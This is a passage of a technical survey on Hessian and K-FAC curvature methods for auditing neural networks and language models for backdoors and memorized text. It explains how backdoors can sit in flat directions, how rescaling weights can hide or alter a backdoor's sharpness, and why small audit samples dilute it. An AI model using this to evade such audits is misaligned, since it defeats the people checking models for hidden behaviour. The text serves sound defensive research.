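where $J_i$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights on input $i$, and $H^{(u)}_i$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. This discards the network's own curvature, including what Dauphin and colleagues found it reveals about gates near their thresholds. In return, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, and Klochkov and Liu can multiply it by a vector with three forward passes and one backward pass. In the model that Meterez and colleagues studied, the large eigenvalues of $G$ and $H$ agreed well. The small ones agreed less well in most runs, which matters because Keenan and colleagues expect backdoors to lie mostly in flat directions.

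The next simplification is to treat each layer separately. The block-diagonal approximation keeps the curvature within each layer, $G_{11}, G_{22}, \dots$, and sets to zero every block that connects two different layers $j$ and $k$:

$$G_{jk} = \frac1N\sum_i J_{i,j}^\top H_i^{(u)} J_{i,k}.$$

These blocks record how similarly the weights of two layers move the outputs. In the gated model, $v$ is in a later layer than $u$ and $b$, so on triggered inputs the matrix becomes

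$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & -5 \\ 5 & 25 & -25 \\ -5 & -25 & 25 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 & -25 \\ 0 & -25 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvalue falls only from 51 to 50, but the approximation has two unrelated sharp directions instead of one and no longer shows that the gate and its output weight belong to the same branch. It would similarly split a backdoor that detects its trigger in an early layer and responds in a late one.

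Granziol and Juarev tested the approximation on the full Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers. They changed all the weights in a random direction and compared each layer's true response with the approximation's prediction. The error was 94% of the true response's size. For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model fine-tuned on programming problems, it was 121%, worse than predicting no response at all. The test is harsh because a random change affects all layers at once, so the cross-layer contributions that the approximation neglects add up. If these contributions are independent, each cross-layer block in Qwen would need to be only about half as strong as the blocks on the diagonal to cause the 94% error. The approximation might be more accurate for a change confined to one or two layers.

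### K-FAC and units that rarely fire

Even one layer's block is usually too large to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 17 million weights, so its block has 280 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates this block using two matrices that have 34 million entries in total.

It relies on the fact that the gradient for a single weight is a product. One factor is the activation $a$ that enters the weight, and the other is the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input of the unit that the weight feeds. For cross-entropy, a layer's Gauss-Newton block is the average of products of such gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC averages the activations and the gradients separately:

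$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

Here $a$ and $g$ are the lists of all activations and gradients in the layer, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The two sides are equal if activations and gradients are independent. In a conditional computation they are far from independent, because the unit that detects the condition is inactive most of the time and receives large gradients precisely when it is active.

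Suppose a weight multiplies the output of a unit that fires on one input in 1,000. When the unit fires, its activation $a$ is 1 and the gradient $g$ at the weight's output is 10. Otherwise, $a = 0$ and $g = 0.1$. The true curvature for this weight is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of $a^2$, 0.001, by the average of $g^2$, about 0.11. This gives 0.00011, which is about 900 times too small.

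The error grows as the condition gets rarer. If a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs and the gradient $g$ is zero on all the others, the true curvature is proportional to $p$, but the K-FAC estimate is proportional to $p^2$. With one triggered input in 100,000, averaging shrinks the curvature by a factor of 100,000, and K-FAC shrinks it by the same factor again. K-FAC can also give a nonzero estimate when the true curvature is zero. This happens when a unit fires only on inputs where $g$ is zero, because K-FAC multiplies two averages that are each nonzero.

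A slice in which every input carries the trigger largely avoids this problem. In the example, $a$ and $g$ would no longer vary, and K-FAC would be exact. The approximation is therefore at its worst on mixed data, which is all an auditor without the trigger has. (Merullo and colleagues nevertheless put K-FAC to good use in separating memorized text from shared computation.)

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ but measures the curvature along each combination of them directly:

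$$G_\ell \approx U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1, s_2, \dots)\,U^\top, \qquad U = U_A \otimes U_S, \qquad s_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top \nabla_\ell)_k^2\big],$$

where $U_A$ and $U_S$ contain the eigenvectors and $\nabla_\ell$ is the layer's gradient. In the single-weight example, $s$ is the average of $(ag)^2$, which is exactly the true 0.1. EK-FAC therefore restores the link between activation and gradient, as long as the hidden computation lies along one of its axes.

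That condition is hard to meet because the axes come from averages over all inputs, so ordinary inputs mostly determine them. If the activations that a trigger causes overlap with ordinary ones, the hidden direction can spread over many axes. If it spreads evenly over 100 axes, each one has only a hundredth of its curvature. EK-FAC ignores connections between axes, so its estimate of the curvature along the hidden direction is also 100 times too small.

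### What each approximation costs

Hong and colleagues measured these errors in networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained simple networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the number of layers, the units per layer and the length of training. To test an approximation of the Hessian, they multiplied a training gradient by the approximation's inverse and then by the true Hessian. A perfect approximation would give back the original gradient, so they counted any difference as error.

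They also tested how well each version predicts the effect of removing training data, which is the purpose of influence functions. For every setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data and compared the rankings of predicted and actual effects. More accurate approximations generally gave better predictions. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

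The table shows each simplification's share of the total error between the full Hessian and K-FAC. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Layers | Units per layer | Epochs | Gauss-Newton | Block-diagonal | EK-FAC axes | K-FAC eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 3.5% | 6.7% | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 0.04% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 41.0% |
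| 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.2% | 9.2% | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 0.1% | 6.6% | 28.5% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 1.3% | 19.9% | 9.1% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | 3.8% | 21.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 9.2% | 19.9% | 26.2% | 44.8% |

The last two columns together account for 71% to 93% of the error in every setting. K-FAC's eigenvalues alone account for most of the error in only five of the eight settings, although the paper's abstract makes this claim in general. In the networks that trained longest, the wrong axes contribute more error than the eigenvalues do, and EK-FAC cannot correct the axes.

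A small part of the error in the matrix can cause much of the decline in prediction quality. After 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton step added 3.5% of the error but caused 72% of the decline. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the connections between layers added 8% of the error and caused 47% of the decline. The approximations might rank differently again for detecting hidden behavior, which the team did not test.

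It is hard to know how much of this carries over to large language models. The networks had no attention, and the researchers ignored all eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in size, so little can be learned from the results about the flattest directions. But as depth increased, the connections between layers grew much stronger and the K-FAC axes matched the true ones less well. Language models have dozens of layers, so K-FAC may be less accurate for them. The large errors that Granziol and Juarev found for the block-diagonal approximation also suggest this.

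### Rescaled weights

Even a perfect Hessian would have the scaling problem from the chain of two weights, where the same function can have very different curvature. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised this problem when many researchers believed that flat minima explain why networks perform well on new data. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights $\theta_1$ by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's weights $\theta_2$ by $\alpha$ changes the Hessian to

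$$H(\alpha\theta_1, \theta_2/\alpha) = D\,H(\theta_1,\theta_2)\,D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1}I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The paper proves that a suitable $\alpha$ makes the top eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) describes the same rescaling for a single neuron, so an attacker could rescale a backdoor without changing the rest of the network. In the gated model, multiplying $u$ and $b$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $v$ by $\alpha$ leaves the backdoor working equally well but changes the top eigenvalue on triggered inputs from 51 to $\alpha^2 + 50/\alpha^2$. This is 5,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all of it in $u$ and $b$, and falls to a minimum of 14.1 at $\alpha = 2.66$, where it is split equally between the two layers.

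Rescaling also explains some of the flat directions an auditor would find. Moving $(v, u, b)$ slightly along (−5, 2, 1) rescales the hidden branch without changing its output, so this direction is flat on every slice, including the triggered one. Every ReLU unit has such a direction. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this kind of flatness to how a network represents its function rather than to the function itself.

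The usual remedy is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight, as Cheng and colleagues do. In the gated model, this gives a top eigenvalue of 150 for every $\alpha$. *Minimum sharpness* (Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi, 2021) instead uses the lowest sharpness among all rescaled versions of a network, which would be 14.1 for the gated model.

Neither remedy accounts for every symmetry in a transformer. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), one can multiply one of an attention head's weight matrices by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next matrix. This multiplication mixes the weights together, and dividing by each weight's size does not correct for that.

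Researchers have mostly judged normalized sharpness by whether it predicts performance on new data, with mixed results. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) compared 56 image transformers and found that the correlation between normalized sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that measures with the same invariance can still differ in how well they correlate with generalization.

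Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the weight change matters more than the choice of statistic. They looked at pairs of image classifiers where one had both lower sharpness and smaller weights, and counted how often that classifier generalized worse. For one architecture, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the normalized Hessian trace, but in only 3.4% when they measured it by the rise in loss after random changes of about half each weight's size. For one other architecture, none of the measures they tried worked. A measure that fails to predict test error might still distinguish two slices of data in a single network. But the advantage of larger changes fits the gated model, where only a large change can open the gate.

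### Small slices and small eigenvalues

Slices for detecting hidden behavior are often small, and curvature estimates from few inputs are noisy. Klochkov and Liu give a condition that bounds this noise for the Gauss-Newton matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, it implies that an estimate from $n$ tokens satisfies

$$(\text{relative error})^2 \lesssim \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{n\lambda}.$$

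For Mistral, the trace is about 570,000. With 200 tokens, the bound for the largest eigenvalue is 100%. With 1,000 tokens, or perhaps twenty short prompts, the bound is still 100% for an eigenvalue of 1,100, a fifth of the largest. An eigenvalue a million times smaller than the largest would require about 200 million tokens for the same bound. The condition also assumes that gradients from different tokens are mostly uncorrelated, which may not hold for twenty variations on the same prompt.

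Larger samples give stable spectra. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between spectra estimated from 10 million and 100 million tokens, and Granziol and Juarev found almost no change in Pythia-160M's spectrum when they used 30 times as much data. But a spectrum describes large groups of eigenvalues, and it can stabilize at a much smaller sample size than any single flat direction does.

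Small slices also produce flat directions because they contain so few tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each predicted token contributes at most 31,999 nonzero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton matrix. In a model with 7 billion weights, a slice of 1,000 tokens therefore leaves at least 99.5% of directions perfectly flat, however much they affect the model's output on other inputs.

Methods that invert the matrix, such as influence functions, are especially sensitive to small eigenvalues. If the true value is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.00005, the inverse doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. The standard remedy, called damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue. Klochkov and Liu use 5 in an illustration, which makes eigenvalues of 0.0001 and 0.01 practically indistinguishable. Damping thus stabilizes the calculation by erasing differences among the flattest directions. (The local learning coefficient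 does not require the Hessian at all, but estimating it by sampling weights introduces other errors.)

Computing time and storage limit what researchers can do about these problems. Granziol and Juarev needed 22 seconds on eight GPUs to compute one Hessian-vector product for a model with 32 billion weights, using 80 text sequences. At that rate, 1,200 Lanczos steps would take more than seven hours per slice, and storing the vectors at four bytes per number would require about 150 terabytes. K-FAC and EK-FAC need only a few matrices of modest size per layer, and researchers have used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with as many as 50 billion weights.

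## Comparing Hessians between slices of data

The largest eigenvalues of a Hessian and their directions are the easiest parts to estimate, so the direct tests of slice comparison have relied on them. The reasoning is that if two computations in a network use different weights, the loss on inputs that trigger only one computation should be sharp along directions in which the loss on inputs that trigger only the other is flat.

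### Digits and patterns in one classifier

In 2023, Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob built a small image classifier with two such computations. They started with 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They generated random 6-by-6 grids of black and white squares, gave each grid a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged it to the size of a digit image. Each training image was the average of a digit and a grid with the same label, so a network could determine the label from either one.

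The network learned to use both the digit and the pattern. After training only on averaged images, it correctly classified about 95% of them, more than half of the pure digits, and more than half of the pure patterns. Guessing would give 10%. For the main experiments, the two researchers added some pretraining so that the network was accurate on all three kinds of image.

They then computed the top eigenvectors of the Hessian twice, once on pure digits and once on pure patterns. To damage one ability and keep the other, they changed the weights by

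$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^\top V)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a top eigenvector for the slice to be damaged, the rows of $V$ are the top eigenvectors for the slice to be preserved, and $t$ sets the length of the step. The matrix in parentheses removes any part of $v$ that lies along the preserved slice's sharp directions. Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the preserved slice is sharp only along (1, 0). The step is then (0, 0.8) times $t$. If $v$ were also (1, 0), nothing would remain, and the method could not separate the two abilities.

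When Rimsky and Vaintrob moved this network's weights along such a step, the loss was highest on the slice they wanted to damage, lowest on the one they wanted to keep, and in between on the averaged images. They could remove either the digit ability or the pattern ability this way, and concluded that the two were independent, at least in their sharpest directions.

This is good evidence that slice Hessians can distinguish two computations, but the test was easier than finding a backdoor. The researchers had a pure slice for each ability, and getting one for a backdoor would require triggered inputs. Both abilities were also active on every training image, whereas a backdoor is inactive on clean ones.

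### Why one mixed slice is not enough

A model with two weights shows what goes wrong without pure slices. Let the output be $w_1d + w_2s$, where $d$ is the evidence from the digit and $s$ the evidence from the pattern. A pure digit has $(d, s) = (1, 0)$, a pure pattern (0, 1), and an averaged image (½, ½). With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessians are

$$H_{\text{digit}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{pattern}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{average}} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

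Each pure slice has one sharp direction, which corresponds to a single ability. On the averaged images, the loss is sharp along (1, 1), which strengthens both abilities, and flat along (1, −1), which strengthens one and weakens the other. Both eigenvectors mix the two abilities, so sorting them into two groups would not separate digits from patterns.

Rimsky and Vaintrob ran into this difficulty when they tried to find the abilities without labeled slices. When they knew one ability and looked for the other, a modified method worked reasonably well, though not as well as having both slices. Without that knowledge, they failed many times before succeeding on a simpler network that did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained a second network to push the first one's weights away from their trained values along certain Hessian eigenvectors. After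 a push of 10 units, the circuits for the addition were still recognizable. After 15 units, one circuit broke, which allowed them to identify it. Isolating the circuit therefore required a large change in the weights, and the curvature at the trained weights only guided the push.

Both networks were tiny by current standards, and the two researchers considered the version without labeled slices the least likely to work in large models. They estimated that the computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, and suggested studying large models one layer or one group of weights at a time. This would take less computation but, like the block-diagonal approximation, would split any behavior that spans several layers.

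### Sharper minima in backdoored classifiers

A second line of work compares whole models. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) report in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that image classifiers trained on poisoned data end up at sharper minima than those trained on clean data. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of the training images for most attacks. Purification means removing the backdoor, here by further training on a small set of clean images.

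| Attack | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Accuracy on clean images | Top eigenvalue after purification | Trace after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 6,626 | 93.0% | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| Blend | 715.5 | 7,598 | 94.1% | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| TrojanNet | 616.3 | 8,046 | 89.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 7,109 | 92.5% | 1.2 | 8.4 |

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that a clean model had a top eigenvalue of 20.1 and a lower trace than a backdoored model. Across eight attacks in the 2024 paper, the backdoored models had top eigenvalues between 514 and 718, or 26 to 36 times the clean value.

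That difference is very large, but its meaning depends on which images were used to compute the Hessian, and the two papers describe them differently. The 2023 paper specifies the clean training set. The 2024 paper specifies training images with their true labels, and its proof explicitly includes triggered images, labeled with the class they actually show. Yet both papers report identical eigenvalues for the four attacks in the table.

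If the team computed the Hessian on only clean images, an auditor could find the same sharpness without knowing the trigger. If they included triggered images with their true labels, much of the sharpness might come from those labels. Each Hessian used a single batch of 200 images, about 20 of which would carry the trigger at a 10% poisoning rate. A backdoored model confidently misclassifies triggered images, and in the gated model, scoring a confident hidden response against the correct label raised the top eigenvalue about 150-fold. The weights would also not be at a minimum of a loss that uses true labels for triggered images.

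However, wrong answers may be only part of the explanation. Two of the eight attacks poison only images that keep their correct labels, so the poisoned training images would not conflict with what the model learned. The top eigenvalues for these attacks were still 718 and 514.

Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem. It assumes that the gradient of the loss on any input $x$ changes at a limited rate as the weights change:

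$$\|\nabla\ell(x,\theta_1) - \nabla\ell(x,\theta_2)\| \le L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

Let $L_c$ be the smallest constant that satisfies the condition on clean inputs, and $L_b$ the smallest that satisfies it on triggered inputs with their true labels. By the theorem, $L_c < L_b$, and the loss over all inputs satisfies the condition with $L_b$. Because the top eigenvalue cannot exceed this constant, a backdoored model may be sharper than a clean one.

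But a higher upper bound doesn't imply a higher value. The proof that $L_c < L_b$ is also informal. The reasoning is that a few weights are highly sensitive to the trigger, so a small change to them disables the backdoor and greatly alters the gradient on triggered inputs, while the gradient on clean inputs changes less. This is plausible but close to what the theorem is supposed to show. In ReLU networks, the gradient can also jump when a gate opens, so there may be no finite $L$.

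The theorem also does not account for dilution. If a fraction $p$ of inputs carry the trigger, the average loss satisfies the condition with the smaller constant $(1-p)L_c + pL_b$. With $L_c = 1$ and $L_b = 100$, the constant is 10.9 when one input in ten carries the trigger, but only 1.001 when one in 100,000 does.

The purification method tests the link between sharpness and backdoors from the other side. It fine-tunes the model on clean images while minimizing

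$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is built from products of gradients and stands in for the Hessian. The original weights are $\bar\theta$, and $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix at those weights, computed on clean images. The second term penalizes curvature. The third holds in place the weights that the model's behavior on clean images is sensitive to and lets the others move freely. It therefore uses a measurement from one slice of the data to protect normal behavior.

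Purification lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 0.1% and 2.6% in eight attacks. But without the curvature penalty, the rate still fell to between 2.7% and 6.4%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the method. In the 2023 paper, ordinary fine-tuning of all weights on clean images reduced the top eigenvalue to between 2.3 and 4.7, well below the clean model's 20.1. Fine-tuning may therefore flatten the loss even in a model without a backdoor. Measuring a clean model's top eigenvalue before and after the same fine-tuning would show whether it does.

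### A later test with a small effect

Sharpness also depends on how the backdoor came about. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, note that backdoors not produced by ordinary training can lack it. Their own experiments suggest that even ordinary poisoning does not always cause it. They trained logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, on handwritten digits, and found that poisoning raised the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian only marginally. (The input Hessian changed much more.)

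They explain this using linear regression, where the Hessian depends on the inputs but not the labels. Its largest eigenvalues come from the distances between the average images of the classes. Adding a trigger $\delta$ to a fraction $\alpha$ of the images moves these averages by at most about $\alpha|\delta|$. For example, if 1% of images carry a trigger one fifth as large as the distance between two class averages, the averages move by no more than 0.2% of that distance, so the largest eigenvalues hardly change.

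In a deep network, however, the Hessian also depends on learned features, and training on poisoned data can create features that respond strongly to the trigger. Both results can therefore be correct, but they show that a backdoor need not make the loss sharper. Keenan and colleagues found that a backdoor lies in comparatively flat directions of the clean Hessian.

### Harmless slices differ too

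Even in a model without hidden behavior, two slices rarely have the same Hessian. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced the large eigenvalues of image classifiers to the classes they distinguish. With $C$ equally common classes, the typical spectrum consists of

- one very large eigenvalue, due to the average gradient over all examples;
- $C-1$ large eigenvalues, due to differences between the classes' average gradients;
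- $C(C-1)$ smaller ones, due to differences in the average gradient between pairs of a true class and a class the model might have chosen instead;
- a bulk of small eigenvalues, due to variation among examples within these groups.

For ten classes, the first three groups contain 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues. Papyan tested the explanation by subtracting each source of variation in turn, and the corresponding group disappeared from the spectrum. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) had predicted the sizes of the outliers by averaging gradients, without computing any eigenvalues. The language model that Meterez and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern, with roughly as many large eigenvalues as tokens in its vocabulary.

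A change in the mix of classes therefore changes the Hessian. Suppose an auditor compares clean images from ten classes with triggered images that the model assigns to a single class. The triggered slice would lack most of the differences between classes, but so would a slice of only cats. A backdoor might add an outlier eigenvalue if its inputs form a separate group in the network, but so could any other distinct subgroup, such as cats photographed at night.

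Small groups can also have a disproportionate effect. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) links the rise in sharpness that often occurs during training to outliers that pull a network in opposite directions. For example, if some photographs with a large blue sky show airplanes and others show birds, putting more weight on "blue" improves the predictions for one group and worsens them for the other.

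Gradients from different examples can cancel when averaged, while their curvatures add up. Suppose 1% of images have a sky feature of strength 10, half of them airplanes and half birds, and the remaining 99% have some other feature of strength 1. If a logistic classifier gives every image a probability of 0.5, the gradients from the sky images cancel, but each sky image has a curvature of $0.25 \times 10^2 = 25$, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. The sky images therefore contribute 0.25 to the average curvature and the others contribute 0.2475, so 1% of the data produces about as much curvature as the other 99%.

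This makes small slices unreliable. A random batch of 200 images contains two sky images on average, but about 13% of batches contain none, and 14% contain four or more, which at least doubles the curvature along the sky direction. Two batches can therefore have very different curvature even though the model behaves normally on both.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two slices should differ only in the condition being tested. To test whether a tag in the prompt triggers hidden behavior, a researcher can compare the same prompts with that tag and with a harmless tag of equal length and rarity. For images, the classes should also match. Keenan and colleagues did this in their small digit network, where the 50 trusted and 50 clean images all belonged to class 0, the backdoor's target class. Repeating the measurement on many random pairs of ordinary slices shows how large a difference chance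 produces.

The slices also need to have similar losses, because of saturation. One can pair examples with similar losses, or leave the factor $q(1-q)$ out of the calculation. The labels should be chosen the same way for both slices. For a known backdoor, one could measure the curvature on clean images, on triggered images labeled with the model's own answers, and on triggered images with their true labels. Comparing the three would show how much of the sharpness that Karim and colleagues found comes from the labels.

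Finally, the researcher needs a clean reference model with the same architecture and training. Let $\lambda_S$ be the top eigenvalue on the suspicious slice and $\lambda_C$ the one on its matched control. A useful statistic is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\lambda_S^{\text{suspect}}}{\lambda_C^{\text{suspect}}} - \log\frac{\lambda_S^{\text{reference}}}{\lambda_C^{\text{reference}}}.$$

If the suspect model has eigenvalues of 60 on the suspicious slice and 20 on the other, and the reference model has 45 and 15, both ratios are 3 and $\Delta$ is zero. The suspicious slice is sharper, but it would be sharper in a clean model too. If the reference model has 20 on both slices, the threefold difference is specific to the suspect model. Using ratios within each model also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the effect of rescaled weights.

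The reference model should perform as well as the suspect model on ordinary inputs. In the table, the model with the TrojanNet backdoor made more than twice as many errors on clean test images as the clean model, so the two differed in more than the backdoor. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) compares better-matched models using its own sharpness measure. One experiment compares two image classifiers, both trained for 160 epochs, one of them on data with 1% poisoned images. Another compares small GPT-2-style language models. The backdoored language model has memorized 99.3% of its backdoor examples but matches the clean model's accuracy on ordinary ones.

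The comparison requires more than one clean model because training runs with different random starting weights can end at different curvatures. A few reference models should also contain a harmless conditional behavior, such as answering in French after a certain tag. If these models produce the same $\Delta$ as a backdoored one, the statistic detects conditional behavior in general, and someone still has to find out what the behavior is.

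For a large language model, a clean twin is usually unavailable, because training one would cost as much as training the original. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the public model can serve as a reference, but harmless fine-tuning would also change the curvature. An auditor could estimate the size of that change by fine-tuning the public model on similar harmless data. The auditor would need to know roughly what data the developer used, and the comparison would not help if the hidden behavior was already in the public model.

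## Weight directions that few inputs use

Reciting memorized text is a conditional behavior that arises without an attacker. It is a convenient test case because researchers who have the training data can find many memorized passages, edit the model, and check whether it still recites them. Merullo and colleagues used such passages to test whether rarely used computations show a common pattern in the curvature of a model's weights.

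### How averaging turns sharp directions flat

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp, because a small change to certain weights stops the model from reciting it. Merullo and colleagues describe how the weight directions that are sharp for one example become flat in an average over many examples, and a calculation shows how this happens.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with curvature 100 along a private direction and curvature 1 along a direction that all of them share. On any one example, the private direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one. In the average, a private direction receives 100 from one example and nothing from the other 999, while the shared direction receives 1 from every example:

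$$\frac{100 + 999 \times 0}{1000} = 0.1, \qquad \frac{1000 \times 1}{1000} = 1.$$

The shared direction is now ten times as sharp as any private one. The order flips at 100 examples, where both averages equal 1.

Unlike memorized text, a backdoor uses the same weights for all its triggered inputs. If ten of the 1,000 examples carried one trigger and each had curvature 100 along the backdoor's direction, the average curvature along it would be 1, as high as along the shared direction. A backdoor therefore looks flat only on a slice with very few triggered inputs, such as an auditor's sample of ordinary text.

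### Sorting a weight matrix by curvature

Merullo and colleagues ran OLMo-2 on about 20 million tokens from its training mixture. They recorded the activations entering the weight matrices of each layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and the gradients at the matrices' outputs. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of the gradient covariance, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Any weight matrix $W$ is then a sum of simple components,

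$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

and K-FAC estimates the curvature along each component as $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the sharpest components until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets all others to zero.

For example, if the gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires only the first component, and keeping 75% requires the first two. The choice doesn't depend on the coefficients $C_{ij}$, so the edit can delete large weights as long as they lie in flat directions.

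Before editing the model, the team compared how strongly different texts activate its components. In layer 22 of the 7-billion-weight model, memorized text activated the flattest half of the components 23% more strongly than ordinary text, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text. The contrast was larger in an image transformer the team trained on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. In its last layer, clean images activated the sharpest tenth more than twice as strongly as memorized images. But this comparison projects activations onto the eigenvectors of the activation covariance and uses curvature only to rank those eigenvectors, so the result is partly about activations and not only about curvature.

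### Recitation before and after the edit

For the main test, the team collected passages for which OLMo-2, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly. They also collected 512 famous quotations that the model could finish. They then kept 60% of the curvature in two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. A third method, singular value decomposition (SVD), ranks components by how much they contribute to the weight matrix, which requires no data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

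| Method | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed passages like those on its list but left most quotations intact. K-FAC suppressed both, which suggests that many memorized texts occupy the same part of the curvature spectrum.

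However, SVD did about as well without measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the main directions of the weight matrix may happen to line up with the sharp ones, but they did not test this directly. The evidence for curvature is stronger in their other models. In the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, 28% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 40% survived SVD. In the image transformer, both methods cut the share of memorized wrong labels from 82% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 67% of these images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 59% after SVD. The K-FAC edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67% to 72%.

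The edit probably suppresses memories without erasing them. When the team changed the position of the prompts, the edited language model recited 13.3 tokens on average instead of 6.6. The researchers don't claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

They also needed some known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how strongly. Goodfire, the team's employer, calls the method "not yet mature" in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* and warns that it can be heavy-handed.

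### Arithmetic and rare facts

The K-FAC edit also damaged some useful abilities of the 7-billion-weight model, as the accuracies below show.

| Task | No edit | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
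| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The edited model did about as well as before at logical reasoning and at answering questions from a supplied source, but it got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, it reasoned exactly as before and reached the correct numbers 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

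Goodfire compares the arithmetic result to people's reliance on memorized multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues also consider the opposite explanation, that some flat directions hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms that few inputs use. Removing either kind of structure would cause wrong sums, so we cannot tell from the edit which explanation is right.

### Narrow use and harmful use

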